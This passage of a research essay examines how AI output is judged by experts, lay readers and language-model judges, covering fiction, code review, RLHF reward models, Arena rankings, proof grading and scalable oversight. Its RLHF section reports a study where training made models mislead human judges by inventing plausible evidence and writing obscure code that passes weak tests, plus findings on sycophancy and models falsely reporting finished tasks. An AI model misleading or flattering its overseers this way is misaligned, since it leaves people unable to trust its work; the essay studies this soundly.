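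Even the 16.4 percent is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because a cliché is both a fault and a sign of AI. An editor in 1990 would have cut "kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions" as a cliché. A reader today may object to it for the same reason, or because it reminds them of ChatGPT. The two reactions may not be separate, because AI models overuse some phrases so much that people who read a lot of AI text will tire of them sooner.

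Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts, so if experts also chose a human excerpt less often when it contained more clichés, the experts would probably be reacting to the clichés as faults. A reader might still take a clichéd human passage for AI, but less often than they would real AI text.

### When readers know, or think they know

Labels have a clearer effect, because researchers can put different labels on the same text. In the first experiment in Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told each reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, and believing that a person was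 the author raised scores by about 3 percent.

The label therefore mattered less than the story. The label's effect is the more secure of the two findings, because it comes from comparing the same stories under different labels. The preference for AI rests on only three human stories and three AI ones, and three better human stories might have reversed it. The label's effect also depended on the reader, since people with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI.

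Labels also affected judgments in other experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In the first five, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the text. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed the author was AI, whether the text was poetry or prose and whether the characters were humans, aliens or robots. The bias persisted even when the researchers tried to reduce it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. Swapping the labels changed both the people's and the models' judgments.

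Every reader in the first experiment in *Bot or not* saw a label, so the 3 percent difference may have come from readers rating stories higher when they were labeled as human, lower when they were labeled as AI, or both. A group that read the stories without labels would have shown which. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) found that people rated persuasive writing higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but did not rate it lower when they knew AI was involved.

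AI labels could explain a gap between experts and general readers only if they affected one group more than the other, because a label that lowers everyone's ratings by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. An uneven effect is plausible, since a novelist has more reason than most people to resent AI novels.

### Code with a false AI label

An AI label seems to change how programmers read code before it changes what they conclude about it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 people from 20 software organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The participants averaged seven years of experience. All the code came from open-source projects and predated October 2021, so people had written it, and the researchers then added some faults. They labelled certain sections as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI,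 and each section carried the label for only some participants.

Participants looked longer at sections that had the label, up to 60 percent longer when the code was complex. The distance their eyes jumped between stops, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged the labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 said they had used different criteria, for example by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

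The extra time may not have been due to distrust of AI. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, for example to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. The editor also highlighted the labelled sections, which would draw attention to them whatever the label said. A comparison group given the same highlighting and a description of the task, but told that a human wrote the code, would have separated these effects from distrust of AI.

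The experiment did not assess whether participants found the faults, so we don't know whether the extra time improved their reviews. It also included no beginners. It does suggest that maintainers may read patches differently if they are told which ones come from AI, which is a good reason for the blind review that METR used.

### What survives blind judging

Neither the literary experts nor the general readers knew who had written the passages, so labels can't explain why the experts preferred human writing to prompted AI, or why the general readers slightly preferred AI. Labels also can't easily explain why METR's maintainers rejected so many patches that had passed the tests, although some maintainers may have guessed where a patch came from. The evidence is weaker when it comes from people who knew they were judging AI, such as the reviewers who said in a survey that AI pull requests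 were harder to approve.

Judges in a blind test may still recognize AI work. This matters little for mathematics, since a proof with a missing step is incomplete even if the referee has guessed that an AI wrote it. In code, a reviewer's suspicion could affect a judgment of style, but not whether a patch breaks another feature. Recognition could matter most in fiction, where quality can't be checked in these ways.

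Literary skill probably explains a good part of the gap in fiction. Poets and students disagreed about poems long before AI could write them, and the experts judged the writing of two models very differently even though software could detect both as AI. But the experts' familiarity with ChatGPT may have widened the gap, and no study has measured by how much.

An experiment could separate the effects of knowing the subject and knowing AI by making only some readers familiar with AI writing. Researchers would recruit literary experts and general readers, then randomly assign half of each group to practise telling AI articles from human ones, with feedback, which Penn Engineering reports people can learn to do. The other half would spend the same time reading human articles. Practising on non-fiction would teach readers the habits of AI prose without also teaching them to judge fiction.

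Everyone would then compare the same unlabeled short stories, and guess only at the end whether a person or AI wrote each one. Small changes to some of the human stories would add either a fault that isn't a sign of AI, such as a cliché that AI rarely uses, or a sign of AI that is hardly a fault, such as a character name that AI models use too often.

| Test | If recognition causes the gap | If literary skill causes the gap |
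|---|---|---|
| General readers practise spotting AI | Their preferences move towards the experts' | Their preferences barely change |
| A human story gains an old cliché | Experts choose it about as often | Experts choose it less often |
| A human story gains a typical AI name | Experts choose it less often | Experts choose it about as often |

Both explanations could be partly right, and the sizes of the changes would show how much each contributes. Another group could read the stories with correct or incorrect labels, to test whether experts react to the labels more strongly than general readers do. The practice might have little effect on experts who already know AI prose well, so the researchers should also look for trained writers who have read very little of it. Such people are probably becoming hard to find, especially among those who teach.

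## What happens when models are trained and ranked on non-expert judgements?

A model trained on non-experts' judgements can learn to write fluent but wrong answers, because non-experts reward the fluency and miss the mistakes. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since the best-known experiment had serious flaws. Public rankings of AI models rely on the same kind of preference. Language models can replace human judges cheaply, but in two health fields a model agreed more with lay people than with experts. Models also grade proofs best when they have an expert's solution to compare with.

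### From judgements to a trained model

Many chatbots learn from human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the chatbot on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, most of which people never see. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

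The reward model gives each answer a score r. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(judges prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. During training, the developers adjust the reward model so that its probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

Suppose someone asks whether 1900 was a leap year. One answer says, correctly but curtly, that it wasn't, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The other explains the Earth's orbit in three elegant paragraphs and concludes that 1900 was a leap year because 4 divides it. Of 100 lay judges, 20 know the rule and choose the correct answer. The other 80 miss the error, and 60 of them choose the elegant answer. It wins by 60 votes to 40, and the scores that fit this result best differ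 by

r_elegant − r_correct = ln(60/40) = 0.41

If 95 of 100 judges had known the rule and chosen the correct answer, the difference would have been ln(5/95) = −2.94. Asking another 10,000 lay judges would only measure the 0.41 more precisely. A vote also doesn't record whether the judge liked the conclusion or the prose, so the reward model may learn to reward elegant paragraphs on other subjects too.

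The last stage can turn this small lead into a near certainty. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, with a strength β. In theory, the best the chatbot can do under that penalty is to change its odds of giving one answer over the other as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

If the chatbot gave the two answers equally often before training and β is 0.1, the odds become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but a wrong answer that gets 60 percent of the votes can still be given far more than 60 percent of the time.

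General readers preferred GPT-4o's imitations of famous authors to human-written passages 62 percent of the time, and literary experts did 19 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, the general readers' votes would give the AI passages a reward 0.49 higher than the human ones, and the experts' votes would give them a reward 1.45 lower. But liking clear prose is a matter of taste, not a factual mistake, and a company might reasonably want its chatbot to please general readers. Training on experts' edits, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu did with their model of writing quality, would teach a different taste.

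People also tend to reward agreement. In human preference data that Anthropic had collected for training, Sharma and colleagues found that judges were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *The Polite Liar* argues that judges also penalise answers that admit uncertainty, which would teach a model to sound confident whether or not it has reason to be.

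### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained on flawed rewards. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. They knew Python well, but were closer to novices than to professional programmers.

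The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the students themselves mostly wrote a few easy tests.

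| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. After training on judgements of similar arguments, the judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

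The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the judges had not become lazier. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less often.

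Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000, so it usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model, accuracy rose during training.

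A reward model that never sees the passage is a more extreme case than a hurried non-expert, who may be unable to check a long passage but usually notices some errors. The experiment is therefore decent evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the judge can find out the truth, but poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The critics did not repeat the human judging or the programming experiment. The programming reward depended on running the code, though many of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' ability, so we don't know how much better experts would have done.

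### Public rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena combines the votes using the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

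At the top, the votes barely separate the models. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1,507 points, and the whole top ten had at least 1,492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 15 points means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) = 0.52

or 52 percent of the votes. Several of these models could be equally good, or some could be much better in ways that most visitors don't notice.

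Developers can also tune a model for the voters. In April 2025, Meta submitted to Arena a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's response that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Length is an obvious thing to tune. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

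Arena tries to correct for such effects with "style control". It estimates how much length and formatting, such as headings and lists, sway voters, and takes this out of the models' scores:

log odds that A wins = (skill of A − skill of B) + style effect × (style of A − style of B)

For example, a model that wins 60 percent of its votes has log odds of 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.30 of that, 0.11 remains, so the model would win about 53 percent of votes against equally long answers. Arena has since added a similar correction for emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive.

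These corrections can go too far when an answer is long because it contains something useful. They also can't correct for an error that voters missed, because the data doesn't record that the answer was wrong. In the leap-year example, style control would reduce the elegant answer's lead but give the correct answer no credit for being correct.

Another approach is to rank models separately for expert users. In November 2025, Arena launched Arena Expert, which includes only the hardest requests from expert users, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. It separates the best models more clearly than the general ranking does. Arena also ranks models on requests associated with particular occupations. However, selecting hard requests doesn't verify that voters are qualified to judge the answers. A patient can copy a question from a medical journal without being able to judge the answer,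 and a cardiologist who asks about tax law is voting outside their expertise.

Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 comparisons on a similar service run by Scale AI. They found that a person's profession, and not only the topic, strongly shapes which models they prefer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found in Arena's data that a single overall score hides how models behave on different kinds of request. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on who visits and what they ask.

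In October 2026, Arena added a ranking for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. It covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes facts to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Users may easily notice an unwanted action, but those who can't read code may not notice that a program is unfinished.

### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a judge can replace an expert. The researchers wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. In each field, ten experts (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged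 the same pairs, both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to act as an expert.

| Share of choices that matched | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with experts in both fields. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4 percent, which is what one combined verdict on each of 25 requests would produce. If the researchers counted that way, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the match on only one request per field, and the gap between its agreement with lay people and with experts comes from four or five. The direction is plausible, but the sizes of these differences are very uncertain.

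The written reasons help show what GPT-4 missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts worried that too much information might confuse or frighten a patient.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resembles lay people because its developers trained it on lay people's preferences, but their study didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that neither GPT-4 nor the lay judges noticed the clinical problem, so both chose by organisation and detail. In the study of stories by 60 models and 60 people, the AI judges also sided with the non-experts.

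Judges newer than GPT-4 can still miss a decisive fact. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models. One text pitched investors a for-profit company that would tutor schoolchildren in China, which had banned that kind of business in 2021. Claude still gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, praising its professional tone and formatting. The researchers then had each judge write down background knowledge about the subject before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

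In this example, at least one judge had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it until prompted. Similarly, the marketing staff who reviewed AI analyses of sales data didn't think of holidays.

Overall, making the judges recall such knowledge and write their own rubrics lowered their agreement. Song and colleagues infer that the earlier agreement was based on surface features such as fluency and confident tone. But judges who use different rubrics will disagree more even if their judgement hasn't improved. The researchers reply that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are well established. This makes their explanation more plausible, but agreement among models doesn't show which scores an expert would have given.

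The study also found that judges can rank models consistently while disagreeing about individual texts. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over 100 tasks, the judges' rankings of the 32 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. For individual texts, the correlation was 0.72. The rankings agree more because averaging removes much of the random error and because very weak models are easy to tell from very strong ones. But a chatbot trained with these scores as rewards learns from the scores of individual texts, which are less reliable.

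### Grading proofs with and without a solution

Experts often agree on whether a proof is correct, so mathematics is a good field for testing AI judges. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people graded proofs that five AI models had written for 272 university-level problems. All the human graders had at least taken doctoral courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and each graded only in areas where they had published. Seven language models graded the same proofs.

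The human graders passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent, including about three-quarters of those that the humans had failed. DeepSeek-V3 seemed to match the humans best because it passed 72.2 percent, but that figure hides many errors in both directions. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that the humans failed, and failed 12.3 percent of those they passed. For every 1,000 proofs, this means:

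| | Humans passed | Humans failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 passed | 594 | 128 | 722 |
| DeepSeek-V3 failed | 83 | 195 | 278 |
| Total | 677 | 323 | 1,000 |

It disagreed with the humans on 211 proofs in 1,000, but its overall pass rate was less than five percentage points higher than theirs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge overall, still passed 38 percent of the proofs that the humans rejected.

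The errors varied by subject. Several models were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. In complex analysis, some were harsher than the humans, who accepted routine steps that any specialist would know. Two of the models also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. Stricter instructions made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the humans' when it used a rubric for experts and 0.67 with a rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof.

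AI judges do much better when they can compare a proof with a correct one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a competition problem, a reference solution and an AI-written proof. On 200 proofs, the inexpensive model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 85.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.68, and cost about 100 times as much. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1 percent over four runs, so the two were about equally good. A judge that failed every proof would have matched 71.5 percent of the human decisions, but its kappa would have been 0.

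Grayzel also combined three cheap models into a panel that passed a proof only if all three accepted it. On a set of 1,000 proofs, the panel passed about 7 percent of those that humans had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate in QEDBench was much higher, at 38 percent, though the two studies used different proofs and thresholds. Even so, humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the panel passed.

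*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help an AI grader. On a scale from 0 to 7, OpenAI's o3 differed from the experts by an average of 1.68 points when it was given only the problem and the proof. With both additions, the difference fell to 0.96. The researchers then used their best grader to choose one proof out of 16 for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for choices based on the experts' scores and 2.48 for those of a simple AI judge that only marked proofs right or wrong.

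Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, found an even closer match between AI and human grades when they averaged each model's grades over a set of 30 problems. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.96 on the easier set and 0.93 on the harder one. The AI grader had reference solutions and grading guidelines. In a separate test without either, the best model sorted only 54 percent of individual proofs into the correct category out of four, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

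The close matches thus rely on the expertise of whoever wrote the reference solution. This works well for competition problems, because one solution can help grade thousands of attempts. An open problem has no reference solution, so the judge has to find the missing step unaided.

### Judging work beyond the judge's competence

As AI models improve, even experts will have to judge work they couldn't have produced and may not fully understand. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It is hard to study directly, because when nobody can judge the work, researchers can't tell whether a method of judging it succeeds.

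In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than a group of non-experts, but experts can still check the result. The non-experts try to judge the model's work, or get good answers out of it, using any help except the experts'. The researchers then compare the non-experts' verdicts with the experts'. The non-experts stand in for people in the future who have to oversee a model that knows more than they do.

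One way to measure success is the share of the gap that the help closes:

share of gap closed = (with help − without help) / (experts − without help)

Suppose non-experts get 60 of 100 questions right alone and 81 with a model's help, while experts get 90 right. The help closes (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70 percent of the gap. But if the model alone gets 85 right, the non-experts would do better to copy its answers, so the researchers also have to test the model by itself.

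Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects and on long texts that they didn't have time to read properly. Answer keys replaced live experts. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help, so they must have caught some of its errors.

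In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for different answers to questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. But these judges lacked the text rather than the skill to understand it. A quotation from the story can settle what a character did, but an undergraduate who reads the relevant line of a proof may still not see why it fails.

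Giving human judges help doesn't always improve their judgement. For example, explanations of AI-written assertions didn't make programmers significantly better at judging them. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping human judges hasn't tested the help on subtle, misleading errors. These errors matter most here, because a model trained to please non-experts would have learned to avoid the obvious ones.

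A proof-checking assistant could have the same weakness. The undergraduates in Inglis and Alcock's experiment accepted about half of the clearly wrong arguments. If they followed the verdicts of an assistant as good as GPT-5.2 Pro was in QEDBench, they would accept about 38 percent of flawed proofs, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used very different proofs. To do better, the students would have to recognize when the assistant was wrong, and they might miss the same errors it does.

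## How should an evaluation choose its judges and combine their verdicts?

The right judges depend on what the evaluation is for. A publisher who wants to know whether crime fiction readers will enjoy a story should ask those readers. A literary magazine's editors are better judges of whether the magazine would print it. The method researchers then use to combine the judges' verdicts can change which side wins.

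### Matching judges to the question

| Question | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| Will readers enjoy this story? | People who read that kind of story |
| Should this patch enter the project? | The project's maintainers |
| Does this proof hold? | Specialists in the subject, or a formal check and someone to read the statement |
| Will this explanation help students? | Students, whom the researchers test afterwards |
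| Can a company hand this task to AI? | The people who would use the result |

The last row describes a February 2026 test by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. He tried AI systems on his own tasks and counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result in practice. After two rounds of staff comments, one AI-written post still had so many problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

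A single work can raise several of these questions. For example, physicians can judge whether a medical answer is accurate, and patients can say whether they understand it. If researchers average the two scores, a wrong answer can still score well by being very clear. It would be safer for physicians to remove the wrong answers before patients choose among the rest. Similarly, the ProofRank benchmark for mathematical style compared only correct proofs.

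### Why not always use experts?

Someone who reads for pleasure isn't wrong to prefer the story that's easier to follow. Literary experts might dislike it, but that doesn't reduce anyone else's enjoyment. A company that sells bedtime stories would learn little from a panel of novelists about whether families will want another story.

Experts' standards also change over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who says American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A panel of writing teachers from 1955 might have marked down a story that a panel from 1975 admired. An AI company that trains a model on the judgments of today's experts may be teaching it standards that will go out of fashion.

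When the work is meant for beginners, experts may not notice where a beginner would get lost. A mathematician may like a one-line proof that a school student can't follow. The student's preference isn't a reliable guide either, because an explanation can feel clear but teach very little. This is why the suggestion in the table is to use a test.

These arguments are much weaker when lay judges can't see what matters. Customers can say whether an online shop is pleasant to use, but not whether its code exposes their card numbers. First impressions can also be a poor guide to what lay people want. The general readers who preferred AI excerpts had read at most 450 words of each, and might have tired of the style over a whole novel. A publisher could find out by measuring how many readers finish the book.

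### When the mix of judges decides the winner

Researchers sometimes pool experts and lay judges to get a single score. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results for prompted AI show how much then depends on the mix. On writing quality, AI won 17.3 percent of comparisons among experts and 56.0 percent among lay judges. If experts make up a share p of the pool and these are the rates at which each group chooses AI, the two sides tie when

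0.173p + 0.56(1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 0.06 / 0.387 = 0.155

AI wins if experts are less than 15.5 percent of the pool, and human writers win if they are more.

However, the published percentages count majority verdicts, not individual choices. The 15.5 percent is therefore the weight given to the expert panels' verdicts, and it would be wrong to read it as a share of people. Individual experts chose AI 27 percent of the time, and individual general readers in the larger sample did so 57 percent of the time. With those figures, the tie comes at

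p = (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.57 − 0.27) = 0.23

so experts would have to be about 23 percent of the judges to change the winner.

The two papers on this experiment used panels on either side of that line. Both had three experts per pair, but one had five general readers and the other had 19. If we pooled the individual votes, using the same rates above for both panels, AI would lose with 46 percent of the votes on the smaller panel and win with 53 percent on the larger one.

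Reporting each group separately avoids the problem. If an evaluation must produce one number, its designers should choose the weights before they see the results and base them on the evaluation's purpose. For example, a company that wants to please its chatbot's users could give trained writers a weight of 2 percent if they make up 2 percent of those users. Recruiting more judges from one group shouldn't change the weights.

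### When a majority vote helps

If a work is either right or wrong, a group can be much more accurate than its members. The mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785 for judges who make their mistakes independently. When nine judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right when at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. For p = 0.74, the sum is 0.94. For p = 0.49, it is 0.475, slightly worse than a single judge.

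Both values of p come from the Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions. They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the wrong ones. A majority of nine such programmers, if independent, would accept almost every correct assertion but still miss more than half of the wrong ones. Requiring more votes for acceptance would help:

| Votes needed to accept | Correct assertions accepted | Wrong assertions accepted |
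|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 74% | 51% |
| 5 of 9 | 94% | 52% |
| 6 of 9 | 82% | 27% |
| 7 of 9 | 57% | 10% |

The best rule depends on which mistake does more harm. If a wrong assertion could let a bug into a hospital's software, it may be worth rejecting many correct assertions to avoid accepting it.

But real judges often miss the same errors, so the 94 percent figure is too optimistic. Only 10 percent of the programmers recognised the wrong assertion that seemed to remove duplicates. A majority of nine such judges would recognise it less than once in a thousand attempts.

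An average of 74 percent can hide the same problem. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time on four-fifths of the items, and only 10 percent of the time on the rest, which contain an error that most people miss. The average is still

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A majority vote of nine judges would now get almost all the easier items right and almost all the others wrong, so it would be right about 80 percent of the time instead of 94. Adding another hundred judges of the same kind would not help.

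The language models on a panel can also share a bias that averaging their scores does not remove. Gonzalez and colleagues found that four of the models they tested scored university-level proofs higher than human experts did, by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the four models' scores would cancel some random errors but leave an inflation of up to 0.26.

Recruiting judges with different training may help more, since they are less likely to miss the same things. Voting is also the wrong way to settle some disagreements. If eight referees accept a proof and the ninth points to a step that fails, the others should check that step rather than outvote the ninth. Gonzalez and colleagues made such checks possible by having their graders mark where each error occurred and justify their scores.

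### How to check that someone is an expert

The cheapest way to choose judges is to ask people how much they know, but this may not identify the better ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific. They read questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People who rated their own knowledge highly did not make better estimates.

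The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models had varying levels of confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Many questions came from specialist subjects in which few participants were likely to have real training. The study is therefore evidence against relying on self-ratings, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless. Participants judged the answers better when the confidence expressed in the explanations matched the model's internal probabilities, so better information can sometimes help more than different judges.

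Gonzalez and colleagues matched graders to problems using the graders' publications, which are harder to exaggerate. Publications show that a grader knows the subject, but not that the grader reads other people's proofs carefully.

A more direct check is to give candidates some works whose faults the researchers already know. The test needs enough items to separate capable judges from guessers. With 20 yes-or-no items and a pass mark of 15, someone who guesses has only a 2 percent chance of passing, but a judge who is right 74 percent of the time in the long run would fail about four times in ten. The researchers should also score correct and faulty items separately, because a person who approves everything will do well on a test with few faulty items.

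The scores can then set the weight of each judge's vote. If the judges are independent and each is as good at recognising correct work as wrong work, the best weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one strong judge outvotes five weak ones. The formula does not apply to judgments of enjoyment, because nobody can be "right" 90 percent of the time about what other people like.

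To test judges of fiction, researchers can add faults to a story, such as a character who knows something nobody has told her yet. This can show which judges read attentively, but not which have good taste.

### Experts make mistakes and cost money

Even qualified judges should see some pairs twice, ideally some weeks apart and with the two sides swapped, to check how consistent their choices are. In the experiment with literary excerpts, two general readers made the same choice only about 55 percent of the time. That disagreement would mostly reflect taste if each reader repeated their own choices 90 percent of the time, but mostly noise if they repeated only 55 percent of them.

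For correctness, a second judge can catch errors the first one missed. Gonzalez and colleagues told graders to give full credit for a complete proof even if it took a different route from the reference solution. They assigned two experts to each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Settling disagreements this way works well when one expert has overlooked an error. It works less well when experts have different standards, such as how much a proof may leave to the reader, because it turns a divided opinion into a single "correct" grade. Publishing the original grades as well would preserve the disagreement.

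Another weakness of their grading procedure is that GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, which the human experts then revised to match their own standards. GPT-5.2 Pro later turned out to be the most reliable of the AI judges. It may simply be the best judge, but helping to write the criteria the experts used could also have given it an advantage.

The grading took more than 1,000 hours of human time for about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes each. Literary experts are also expensive. In the experiment with imitations of famous authors, they earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, so three expert verdicts on one pair cost $22.50. General readers earned about $15 an hour. If each comparison took them five minutes, 19 verdicts would cost $23.75. The two panels would therefore cost about the same and be about equally consistent, but their verdicts would reflect different tastes.

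Practical constraints can also narrow the pool of judges. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts all lived in the United States because the university's payment system couldn't handle people without an American tax or social security number. This excluded writers in other countries for a reason unrelated to their literary judgement.

If money is short, people evaluating correctness might do better to pay a few experts to write a rubric and check a sample of a language model's grades than to hire non-expert graders. RAND, an American research organisation, found that language models grading with a single rubric were in several cases at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Grading with a language model would be a poor way to find out what readers enjoy, because the aim there is to measure non-experts' opinions.

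### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

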